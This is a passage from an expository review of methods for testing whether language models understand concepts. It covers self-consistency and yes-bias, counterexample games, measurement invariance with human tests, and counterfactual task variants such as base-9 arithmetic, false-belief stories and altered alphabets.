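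More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The coefficient for self-consistency was 1.116 ($p = .036$, with standard errors that allow for correlation within models and within concepts), so a rise of one standard deviation in self-consistency (.21) went with about 26% higher odds of repeating a mistake. When concepts were compared within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 ($p = .66$), so a model was not noticeably more likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts on which it was more consistent.

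The difference between models is uncertain. This part of the study covers only nine models because Mancoridis and Hitzig had to drop Gemini 3, and standard errors of this kind tend to be too small with so few. The result also depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without that test, the coefficient is 0.617 and no longer statistically significant ($p = .236$).

Thoroughness may explain any connection between that test and the medical mistakes, many of which were omissions, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care. A very thorough model might give a complete explanation even when asked for an incomplete one. If it then correctly says that nothing is missing, it scores as inconsistent. The same thoroughness would make it less likely to leave out a warning to a patient. In an example from the study, GPT-5 had to give incomplete reasons for a diagnosis of knee pain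 and then judged that the reasons were complete. Mancoridis and Hitzig treat this as a failure to notice a gap, but GPT-5 may have given complete reasons despite the instruction.

The absence of a link within models is also hard to interpret, because the scores for single concepts are so noisy that a real link could have gone undetected. The published standard deviations imply that each test contributed only one outcome per model and concept. They also suggest that the 12 tests have little in common, so a model's consistency on one test of a concept is a poor guide to its consistency on another. If the tests were unrelated, their average would have a standard deviation of about .19, and the actual figure is .21.

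### Why agreement with oneself is weak evidence

If two of a model's answers conflict, at least one of them must be wrong, provided that the questions are clear. Answers that agree may still both be wrong, as when a model consistently mistakes weak dominance for strict dominance.

A model that lacks the concept can produce the same agreement if it tends to say yes. Ten of Mancoridis and Hitzig's 12 tests end in a yes-or-no question, and in all ten, yes counts as agreement. Even after writing an example that is supposed to be invalid, the model must answer whether the example is *invalid*. A model that always said yes would get a perfect score on these ten tests. If it scored at chance on the other two, its average would be .83, above the actual average of .66 in the medical part of the study. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the correction assumes a model without the concept would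 say yes only half the time.

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) found that some models lean towards yes on simple comprehension questions, such as whether a bartender blended a cocktail. The models in the consistency study didn't always say yes. Mistral Large agreed only 28% of the time that its own invalid examples were invalid. But some models may say yes more readily than others, and this alone could make them look more consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated this tendency from consistency.

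The earlier incoherence test handled this problem better. Half the examples were supposed to be instances of the concept and half were not, and the question was the same for both. A model that always said yes would therefore contradict itself half the time and score the same as a model that answered at random.

For strict dominance, an evaluator can also check each game with a short program. The possible results are then:

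| | Model says the game has the property | Model says it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Program finds the property** | Both steps right | Wrong judgement |
| **Program does not find it** | Both steps wrong, but they agree | Wrong game, right judgement |

A self-consistency test does not distinguish between the two results in the left-hand column, although only the upper one supports a claim of understanding. It also does not distinguish between the two in the right-hand column, although the model judges correctly in one of them. An evaluator can tell all four results apart by using the program.

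### Repairing definitions against counterexamples

Most concepts have no program to check them, but people can judge the results. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested definitions as philosophers do. They started with a simple definition of each of 20 everyday concepts, such as "A game is an activity done for fun". One copy of a model looked for a case that the definition gets wrong, another revised the definition to handle it, and the process repeated. This is harder for a model than reciting a definition, because the original wording is of little use once the first copy has found a fault in it.

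Some of the counterexamples were good. For example, a model answered the definition of a game with a professional poker player who is stressed and not having fun. Many others were bad. Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written and accepted 32% of them on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same cases. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a human rater and the model, the model accepted the counterexample. An evaluator who measured only whether the model agreed with itself would have got a rate almost twice the human one.

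The human raters also often disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was between .10 and .38 for each pair of raters. It was .42 between the model and the raters' majority verdict. So the main problem seems to be that the model accepted too many counterexamples, not that it couldn't distinguish better ones from worse ones.

Drucker and Mahowald also ran chains of 50 rounds in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 took turns at random. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, often by adding lists of special cases. Their accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The share of counterexamples that Opus 4.5 accepted fell from 48% to 9%. The accuracy ratings give little evidence that this share fell because the definitions had become so accurate that few real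 counterexamples were left. Since the models had to revise the definition each time, most of the later revisions were responses to faults that weren't there.

The models were also inconsistent about what some concepts require. In chains where Opus 4.5 played every part, the idea that an expert must understand principles, not just know a lot, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain. By contrast, almost every chain kept the idea that forgiving someone means giving up resentment. The model may understand forgiveness better than expertise, or expertise may be harder to define. Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the game under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether philosophers' definitions would have been more stable after ten rounds.

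## Whether tests made for people measure the same thing in models

If philosophers played the counterexample game, their definitions might stop changing sooner than a model's. To conclude that the philosophers understand the concepts better, a researcher would also need measurement invariance, which means that the game measures the same thing in people and models. Psychologists check for this when they give a test to a new population, such as speakers of another language.

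### Equal understanding, equal chance of each answer

The formal definition comes from Meredith (1993), and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to language models. Let $X$ be the answers to a test, $\xi$ a test-taker's level of the construct, and $g$ the group, here people or models. The test is invariant if

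$$P(X = x \mid \xi, g) = P(X = x \mid \xi)$$

for every set of answers $x$, every level $\xi$ and both groups. At any given level of understanding, then, a person and a model have the same chance of giving each answer. One group may still score higher on average, but only because it understands more.

Nobody can observe $\xi$, so psychologists test the property indirectly, using a factor model for each question $i$:

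$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the question's loading and $\varepsilon_i$ its error, as in the factor equation for benchmark scores. The added intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected score of someone at the average level of the construct. Researchers first check whether the same questions group into the same factors in both populations (configural invariance). If they don't, the test may be measuring different constructs, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* rules out comparing scores. Researchers then force the loadings to be equal and see whether the model fits much worse (metric invariance), and finally do the same with the intercepts (scalar invariance).

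Tests often pass some of these steps and fail others. In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples had equal loadings on every scale but unequal intercepts. The researchers could therefore compare how the scales related to one another in the two samples, but had to be cautious about comparing average scores. The claim that a model beat the average student also requires equal intercepts, because it compares averages.

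### Checking a single question

A test can be invariant except for a few questions. Suppose a question on strict dominance gives each café owner five strategies and shows the payoffs in a plain-text table. A person who doesn't understand strict dominance picks the row with the largest payoff and gets the question wrong, which is evidence about their understanding. A model that understands strict dominance compares the right rows but takes one number from the wrong column. Its wrong answer is mostly evidence about how well it reads tables.

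Psychologists call this differential item functioning. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) defines it as people from different groups having unequal chances of answering a question correctly although they match on the ability being tested. The usual way to match them is by their scores on the rest of the test. Here are invented results for the five-strategy question, with 200 people and 200 models matched on 20 other questions:

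| Score on the other questions | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–14 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| 15–20 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure combines the score bands into one odds ratio. Let $C$ and $I$ be the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, $p$ and $m$ people and models, and $N_k$ the number of test-takers in band $k$:

$$\frac{\sum_k C_{pk} I_{mk}/N_k}{\sum_k I_{pk} C_{mk}/N_k} = \frac{20 + 20}{5 + 5} = 4$$

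A ratio of 1 would mean that the question works the same way for people and models. Here, the odds of a correct answer are four times as high for people as for models with similar scores. In the item response model from the section on correlations, this is equivalent to the question being $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ units of ability harder for models.

*Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) attributes such gaps to a second, "nuisance" dimension that affects the answer in addition to the ability being tested. Here, that dimension is table reading. Test developers often delete such questions, but an evaluator could instead present the payoffs in sentences and see whether the gap disappears.

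The procedure can miss an unfair question when the matching questions share its flaw. If all 21 questions use tables, misreading the tables also lowers the models' scores on the other 20, so a model gets matched with people who understand less than it does. The five-strategy question may then look fair. The evaluator needs good reason to think that at least some of the matching questions work the same way in both groups. The procedure also needs many models, and it can't show why a particular model got a question wrong.

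According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), checks for differential functioning are at an early stage even between families of models, and hardly anyone has tried to put people and models on a common scale.

### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop treating a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human attribute. They compare this practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead.

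Test designers choose and weight questions based on the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and models don't belong to that population. The construct a test measures may not apply to models either. For example, psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and models may vary in quite different ways.

They also object that many comparisons could hardly have failed to find a similarity between models and people. On a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, average human scores often lie near the midpoint (between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample). About half the statements are usually reversed, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the extraversion score. A program that answered "strongly agree" to every statement would score 5 on one half and 1 on the other, for an average of 3, which looks like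 an ordinary human personality.

Their main evidence comes from an earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), which compared the now-old models GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had filled in a questionnaire online. The study measured how much more a test-taker agreed with statements than their content warranted, on a scale where strongly agreeing with everything would score 4. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of the people, which is unusual but within the human range.

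Each model answered a second questionnaire 100 times, playing a different character each time. People's answers group into five traits, but no model's answers did. The researchers also checked how well each trait divided into its three intended parts, using an index for which 1 is a perfect fit and .95 is acceptable. The index was .90 for people and between .39 and .61 for the models. Because the models failed this first step, testing for equal loadings or intercepts would have been pointless. Yet the usual reliability statistic was at least .90 for GPT-4, slightly higher than for people, so a researcher who looked only at reliability would have seen nothing wrong.

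Sühr and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a statement about being inventive. It loads .60 on open-mindedness in people but only .25 in 100 runs of GPT-4, so the trait explains 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's.

Like the study of Amazon questionnaires, both experiments treat repeated runs of one model as a population, so they give little evidence about differences between separately trained models. Two still more recent papers report consistent results. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes much of models' apparent profiles to response habits, such as a tendency to agree. In *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), a short human questionnaire gave no interpretable factors for conversational agents, but one designed for them did. That result supports the constructive part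 of Sühr and colleagues' proposal, which is to build tests around the ways models differ.

Personality tests are easier to criticize than ability tests, though. A question about strict dominance has a right answer that follows from the payoffs, and a model can't get it right just by being agreeable. But the inference from right answers to understanding may not carry over from people to models. The evidence from ability tests is mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the order in which people find questions difficult, but that this varies widely between subjects and tests. In one example, estimates of a question's difficulty were typically off by 1.90, on a scale where the questions ran only from −2 to 2. If some questions are easy for people and hard for models, or the reverse, the same total score can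 reflect different abilities.

The same doubt applies to comparisons among models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training on law would raise a model's overall score much more than extra training on chemistry. They accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably if the models learned from the same data, a condition that comparisons between humans and models never meet.

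### Human tests as a starting point

Researchers can start from the tasks psychologists have spent decades designing to separate one ability from another. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, suggest using human abilities as a template for what to look for, without treating them as necessary conditions for having the ability. Freiesleben uses a theory of human ability in a similar way. This approach is compatible with most of what Sühr and colleagues say, since they object to how people interpret the scores but accept that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative.

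Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that if a model matches people on a task but solves it differently, it can't really have the ability. They would count a model as able to add even if it used a general method that no person uses, because the method, unlike a table of memorised sums, works for any numbers. They also argue that if an ability is defined partly by its biological implementation, models will lack it by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

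On a question about strict dominance, a student might cross out rows one at a time while a model compares all the payoffs at once. Measurement invariance allows this difference as long as a student and a model that understand the concept equally well have the same chance of giving each answer.

Different methods tend to fail on different questions, which is why the potemkin framework includes the condition that models and people make similar mistakes. The possibility that models work differently from people is therefore a reason not to dismiss their successes, but also to test them more widely than one would test a person.

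### What a fair human baseline needs

Mancoridis and colleagues compared models with how they assumed people would perform. Using human data instead takes some care, as a dispute about grammar shows. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Millière and Rathkopf note that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen (2023) gave models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

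Models and people should also get the same materials. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In one task, people hear a list of 16 words and then recall as many as they can. The models recalled 13.5 words on the first attempt and people recalled 7.2, but the models could still see the list, so Hou and colleagues don't interpret the scores as memory. They didn't test people on the text versions, so any difference between models and people could come from the change of format.

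In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this problem by generating both the web page that people see and the prompt that models receive from one specification. They converted 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly about everyday reasoning such as who deserves blame for an accident, and ran 50 models on them. For text experiments, the best model's average answers shared 59% of their variance with people's, compared with 93% between two halves of the human sample (corrected for the smaller size of each half).

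Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants to check whether converting the experiments had damaged them. The new participants' average answers shared 84% of their variance with the original ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's shared 62%. Conversion errors and noisy data therefore explain only part of the gap. The study tested models released up to April 2026, and newer ones may answer more like people.

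Identical test materials can place unequal demands on people and models. A person sees a payoff table as rows and columns, while a model receives it as a string of characters, which made the five-strategy question unfair. Researchers can find such auxiliary demands more easily by altering the task than by giving people and models the same text.

The choice of human participants can change the conclusion. On HANS, a model scoring 85% would have beaten the crowd workers but not the linguists. For strict dominance, comparing a model with the public would mostly show that few people have studied game theory. To find out whether a correct definition is good evidence of understanding in people, an evaluator should recruit people who have just defined the concept correctly, then give them the same games, instructions and access to tools as the models.

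*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a baseline should explain why. These requirements are not specific to chemistry or biology.

### How models and people organise concepts

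Some researchers compare the whole pattern of a model's concepts with the human pattern instead of scoring right answers. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and supplies the word. With 24 examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the exact intended word 89% of the time.

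They then compared the lists of numbers with which the model internally represented the descriptions of different concepts. The similarities between these lists correlated at .776 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are. The correlation was .464 for FastText, an older program that stores one fixed list of numbers for each word.

A harder comparison used pictures of objects. People saw three at a time and chose the odd one out, and the researchers predicted each choice from the model's similarities. The predictions were right 52.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. People disagree about many of these choices, so no method could reach 100%. FastText got 43.5%, and another set of fixed lists, with one for each sense of a word, got 49.7%. Lookup tables that few would credit with understanding anything therefore produced most of the agreement with people.

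Results differ for abstract concepts. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and word association. For each category, they then correlated how often it came up for each word in models' answers with how often it came up in people's.

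The best model's average correlation with people was about .37, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about .97. Models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the three leading models compared in detail resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

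The human participants answered in German about German words, and the models received English translations. Translation probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because a second experiment with other words and categories produced a similar one (.33 compared with .91). Sorting the answers by hand instead of with a model changed the correlations by only about .01.

The human figures compare group averages, in which individual quirks cancel out. A single person's four answers would match the average much less well. A correlation of .37 therefore shows that a model is unlike the average person, but not that it is stranger than every individual. Still, the models resemble one another, which suggests that their difference from people is systematic.

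When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including colour, touch, emotion and morality, the best model's ratings correlated .76 with people's, against a human ceiling of about .89. So models have a good deal of information about how words relate to perception and feeling, and report it when asked, but they don't use it as people do when the task is to say whatever comes to mind.

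### Likeness and understanding

In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) found that larger models in several older families arranged words more like WikiData, a large database of facts, and concluded from this that such models partially understand language. But a model trained on human writing should learn which words people treat as related, whether or not it understands them. FastText, a much simpler program, learns a good deal of this too.

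A model's resemblance to people is better evidence of understanding when the human pattern of answers itself depends on understanding. Of Wu and colleagues' 258 experiments, 11 had published accuracy figures. People averaged 79% on those 11, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%. The better the model did relative to people on an experiment, the more its answers resembled theirs ($r = .72$, 95% confidence interval from .19 to .93). This is expected when people are mostly right, but when they are often wrong, a model has to become less like them to improve. For example, if most students overlook ties when judging strict dominance, a model that never overlooks them will judge it well but answer unlike most students.

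Matching the direction of a human effect is even weaker evidence. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, the test-taker must say whether the current letter is the same as the one two places back. Both people and models are more likely to wrongly report a match when the letter appeared at a nearby position. But models also wrongly reported a match for 33% of other non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people, which suggests that many of the models were not doing the task properly.

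How much a model's differences from people count against its understanding depends on the concept and on what one means by understanding. Someone who thinks that the meaning of "grief" consists partly of feelings and experiences can treat the missing emotions in Chlapanis and colleagues' lists as missing understanding. Strict dominance, however, has an exact definition to check against, so a model makes no error by associating it with payoff tables where a student associates it with rival cafés.

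## Altered and counterfactual versions of a task

A model that calls advertising strictly dominant for Ana may have compared her payoffs, or it may have recognised the prisoner's dilemma and given the usual answer. These two processes would give different results if an evaluator changed the question, so many studies alter a task that models do well on and check whether the answers change as they should.

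### Rewordings, edits and rule changes

Rewording a question should not change its correct answer. The evaluator might replace the cafés with airlines or describe the payoffs in sentences. This tests whether the model has memorised the item, since a model that relies on the original wording will do worse. But a model that answers that advertising is strictly dominant in anything resembling the prisoner's dilemma will pass every rewording, because that answer stays correct.

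An edit is a small alteration that should change the answer, such as raising Ana's payoff of 1 to 3 to create a tie. It detects a model that answers by resemblance or by a surface cue. The subject-object swaps in HANS work this way. The evaluator has to mix edited games with unedited ones, or a model could pass by always answering no.

A rule change alters a usually unstated assumption so that the habitual answer is wrong. Researchers call the result a counterfactual task, and it tests whether a model's procedure still works outside the usual conditions. Suppose the evaluator says that the numbers in the café table are costs, which both owners want to keep low. Not advertising is now strictly dominant for Ana, because it costs her 1 instead of 3 if Ben advertises and 5 instead of 7 if he does not. A model could handle every edit and still fail here if its procedure only works when bigger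 numbers are better.

### The drop in accuracy

The basic measure is the drop in accuracy from the original task to the altered one:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{altered}}$$

A model that relies on the concept should lose almost no accuracy if the altered task is no harder than the original. Often it is harder, so the evaluator also needs to know how much people's accuracy drops. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked people and GPT-4 which of two stories was more analogous to a first story. In the original materials, the correct story often matched the first story sentence by sentence, so they rewrote the correct stories to remove this clue. GPT-4's score fell from 31 out of 36 to 26, or 14 percentage points. People's accuracy fell by 8 points, which suggests that much of GPT-4's drop came from the rewritten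 stories being harder. With only 36 answers per version, the rest of the drop could easily be due to chance.

A model may also fail because it never took in the new rule. To check for this, the evaluator asks a much easier question that depends on the same rule. In the café game with costs, the question could be whether Ana would prefer a 3 or a 5.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments shows how the comparisons work together. It used grids of numbers with one number missing, such as this one, where the answer is 6:

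$$\begin{matrix} 2 & 3 & 4 \\ 3 & 4 & 5 \\ 4 & 5 & ? \end{matrix}$$

In the original task, the gap is always in the bottom right corner. In the altered task, it can be anywhere.

| | Original | Gap moved | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | −5.6 points |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 33.3 points |

GPT-4's drop exceeds people's by $33.3 - (-5.6) = 38.9$ points. If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 34 to 43. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because each person answered ten questions. As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4 to locate the gap in nine versions of a simple grid, and it was right every time. When symbols replaced the digits in a third version of the task, people's accuracy fell by 1 point and GPT-4's by 2, so unfamiliar content alone does not seem to explain GPT-4's trouble with the moved gap.

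The result shows that GPT-4's success depended on the layout in a way that people's did not, but the reason is less clear. GPT-4 produces text from left to right, so an answer at the end of the grid continues the text naturally, while one in the middle requires the model to go back and fill a gap. GPT-4 was also told to give only the answer, so it could not work through the grid in writing. It may have been able to find the pattern but not use it in this layout.

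### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks and tested four models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63 rather than the familiar 62, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three left over. To check that the models had grasped the rule, the researchers also asked them which number follows a given one, such as 28, which is followed by 30.

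The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it reasoned step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Original | Altered | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predict a program's output | Positions in lists start at 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Say whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | One attribute follows the opposite rule | 100% | 61% | 96% |
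| Give objects' coordinates from compass directions | North and south swap | 98% | 71% | 100% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

The drops are not directly comparable, because guessing scores 50% on the chess task. GPT-4's score fell less in chess than in arithmetic, but in chess it lost nearly all of its advantage over guessing.

GPT-4's addition accuracy fell from 98% in base 10 to 39% in base 9, and misunderstanding base 9 explains little of that drop. If GPT-4 had understood base 9 on 90% of questions and then added as accurately as in base 10, it would have scored about $0.90 \times 0.98 = 88\%$.

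When GPT-4 added numbers without reasoning step by step, it scored 82% in base 8 and 23% in base 9. The difficulty of longer sums doesn't explain this gap, since sums have slightly more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10, and more still in base 8. Wu and colleagues attribute such differences to how often each base appears in text. The gap is good evidence that GPT-4's skill at addition depended partly on familiarity.

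GPT-4 also had some general skill, scoring 88% on base-9 arithmetic after seeing 16 worked examples. The examples may have helped it apply a general procedure it already had, or it may have learned the procedure from them. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" did not test people. It suggests that people might do worse under unfamiliar rules when short of time, but could adapt with enough time to think and revise. That is plausible for base-9 arithmetic, but without data on people, nobody can compare their drop in performance with GPT-4's.

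A model can sometimes solve an altered task by converting it back to the original. In the logic task, the researchers made the premises false by replacing words, for example "dogs" with "headphones". A model could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and then solve the familiar version. In the café game with costs, it could put a minus sign in front of every number and look for a strictly dominant strategy as usual. That would be a good solution, but it would only show that the model can translate the new problem into one it can already solve.

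### Mathematics problems, tables and programs

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turns school mathematics questions into templates so that evaluators can produce many versions with different names and numbers. Another version of the benchmark adds a statement that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer, such as the colour of some cups in a question about how many cups a café has left. Models of the time did worse on the altered questions. New names and irrelevant statements should not affect a model that understands the problem, but new numbers are a less clean test because they can make the arithmetic harder.

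Those results are weak evidence of how current models would do. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to evaluate their models. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them, including many mathematics benchmarks, and most of the rest dated from 2025. Deveci and Ataman add that scores often fall when a harder benchmark replaces an old one, either because the questions are harder or because models had seen the old ones in training. The same two explanations could account for a drop on altered questions.

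Newer models still have trouble with some altered tasks. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) uses the same questions to test models on an original database and one with changed facts. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when the answer was in a single cell. Its accuracy dropped by 10 points on questions that required combining tables or slightly longer reasoning, and by 19 points on the hardest questions. The single-cell questions serve as a comprehension check because they show that the model could read and report the changed facts. It failed to keep using them, or reverted to facts learned in training, only when the questions required more work. Stronger models did better, but their accuracy still dropped. Some weak models did so badly on the original database that their accuracy had little room to drop.

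Some studies use "counterfactual" in a different sense, for questions about what would have happened if something had been different. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), models answer questions about computer programs. An interventional question changes an input and asks what the program will do. A counterfactual question also requires the model to use the program's earlier behavior to work out a hidden value, and to keep that value fixed while changing the input. Reasoning models such as o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, were nearly perfect on interventional questions about code but scored under half on counterfactual ones. The counterfactual questions include an extra step and would be harder for anyone, so this gap differs in kind from the drop that Wu and colleagues measured.

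*The Illusion of What If* (2026) found that six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect on open-ended "what if" questions. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. The questions have no ordinary versions to compare them with, so the scores show that the task is hard but not that the models depend on familiar conditions.

### False-belief stories

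Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In a typical version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs says that Sally will look in the basket. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3 answered correctly on stories like this but failed after small edits, such as making a container transparent so that the character can see what is inside.

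Ullman's stories have been online since then, so a newer model may have seen them in training. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote new stories based on the same ideas. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini, and they tested Claude both with and without reasoning. They gave each answer a full mark, half a mark or no mark, depending partly on the explanation.

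Claude got full marks on the standard stories both with and without reasoning. On 14 questions about the edited stories, it got 10 marks with reasoning and 7 without. In one edited story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of understanding.

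With reasoning, Claude lost four marks, all on two stories where the other models also scored almost nothing. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The intended answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because a flower on top of something is visible from the door. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the problem requires picturing the room.

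The story may also be flawed. It says that Adu doesn't know what happened in the room, but not that Adu can see the suitcase on entering, so a reader could reasonably conclude that Adu still believes the flower is on the chest. The researchers did not give the edited stories to people, so nobody knows how many would give the intended answer. Excluding those two stories, Claude got 10 out of 10 when it used reasoning and 7 out of 10 when it didn't. This supports the conclusion about reasoning, though ten questions is a very small sample.

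More reasoning can also make a model attribute false beliefs to characters whose beliefs are correct. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Kim and colleagues (2025) on a set of reworded stories, including some in which the character's belief is correct. The table shows how OpenAI's o3-mini did with different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
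|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

The model o3-mini became almost perfect on false-belief stories, but its average score across both kinds of story did not change. The separate scores suggest that it increasingly treated every story as a false-belief story, which an evaluator would have missed by looking only at the false-belief stories or only at the average. The model is now old, and newer ones may not do this, but finding out requires a test with both kinds of story.

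### The dispute over altered alphabets

In one letter-string analogy, abcd changes to abce, and the question is what ijkl should change to. Most people say ijkm, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 university students on most types of letter-string problem, and suggested that it had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

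Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar problems in its training data. They printed a shuffled alphabet in the question. Its sixth to tenth letters were b, f, z, t and n, and its 21st to 25th were p, d, i, c and s. If bfzt changes to bfzn, then pdic should change to pdis, because n follows t and s follows c in this alphabet. GPT-3 mostly did much worse than people on such problems.

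Lewis and Mitchell extended this by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and by using alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right and GPT-4 got 45%. On the hardest problems, which combined several complications, people got 26% and GPT-4 got 20%. Scores that low leave little room for a drop, so only the easier problems are informative.

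In Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks on altered alphabets, GPT-4 correctly named the letter after a given one every time and the letter before it at least 97% of the time.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the failures came from counting. They argued that a model has to find the letters' positions in an unfamiliar list to see that t and n are one step apart, and models were known to count badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the positions without being told to, and did about as well as people. Ordinary GPT-4 got 21.7% right. The version with code got 22.5% right when told not to use code, so the improvement came from running code rather than from another difference between the versions.

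Lewis and Mitchell answer that the problems don't require counting. A solver only has to understand what it means for one letter to follow another, and doesn't need to know that p is the 21st letter. They also point out that code turns a letter problem into a familiar number problem. With positions in place of letters, the task in the example is to change 21, 22, 23, 24 in the same way that 6, 7, 8, 9 changes to 6, 7, 8, 10. Webb and colleagues accept this description but argue that people also solve new problems by relating them to familiar ones.

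GPT-4 could name the next letter but identified the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. These results can both be right because the analogy has two steps. The solver has to recognise how t relates to n, then apply the same relation to c. Lewis and Mitchell's check covers the second step, but GPT-4 may have been failing at the first. Whether that counts as a failure of analogy or of counting depends partly on definitions, since recognising a relation is a large part of analogical reasoning.

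Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint reports that GPT-4 got 50 of 120 problems wrong even when it could run code. These included all 20 problems in which it had to repair a sequence with one letter out of place. In 16 of those 20, however, its answer followed a different rule that also fitted the example. People often make this kind of error too.

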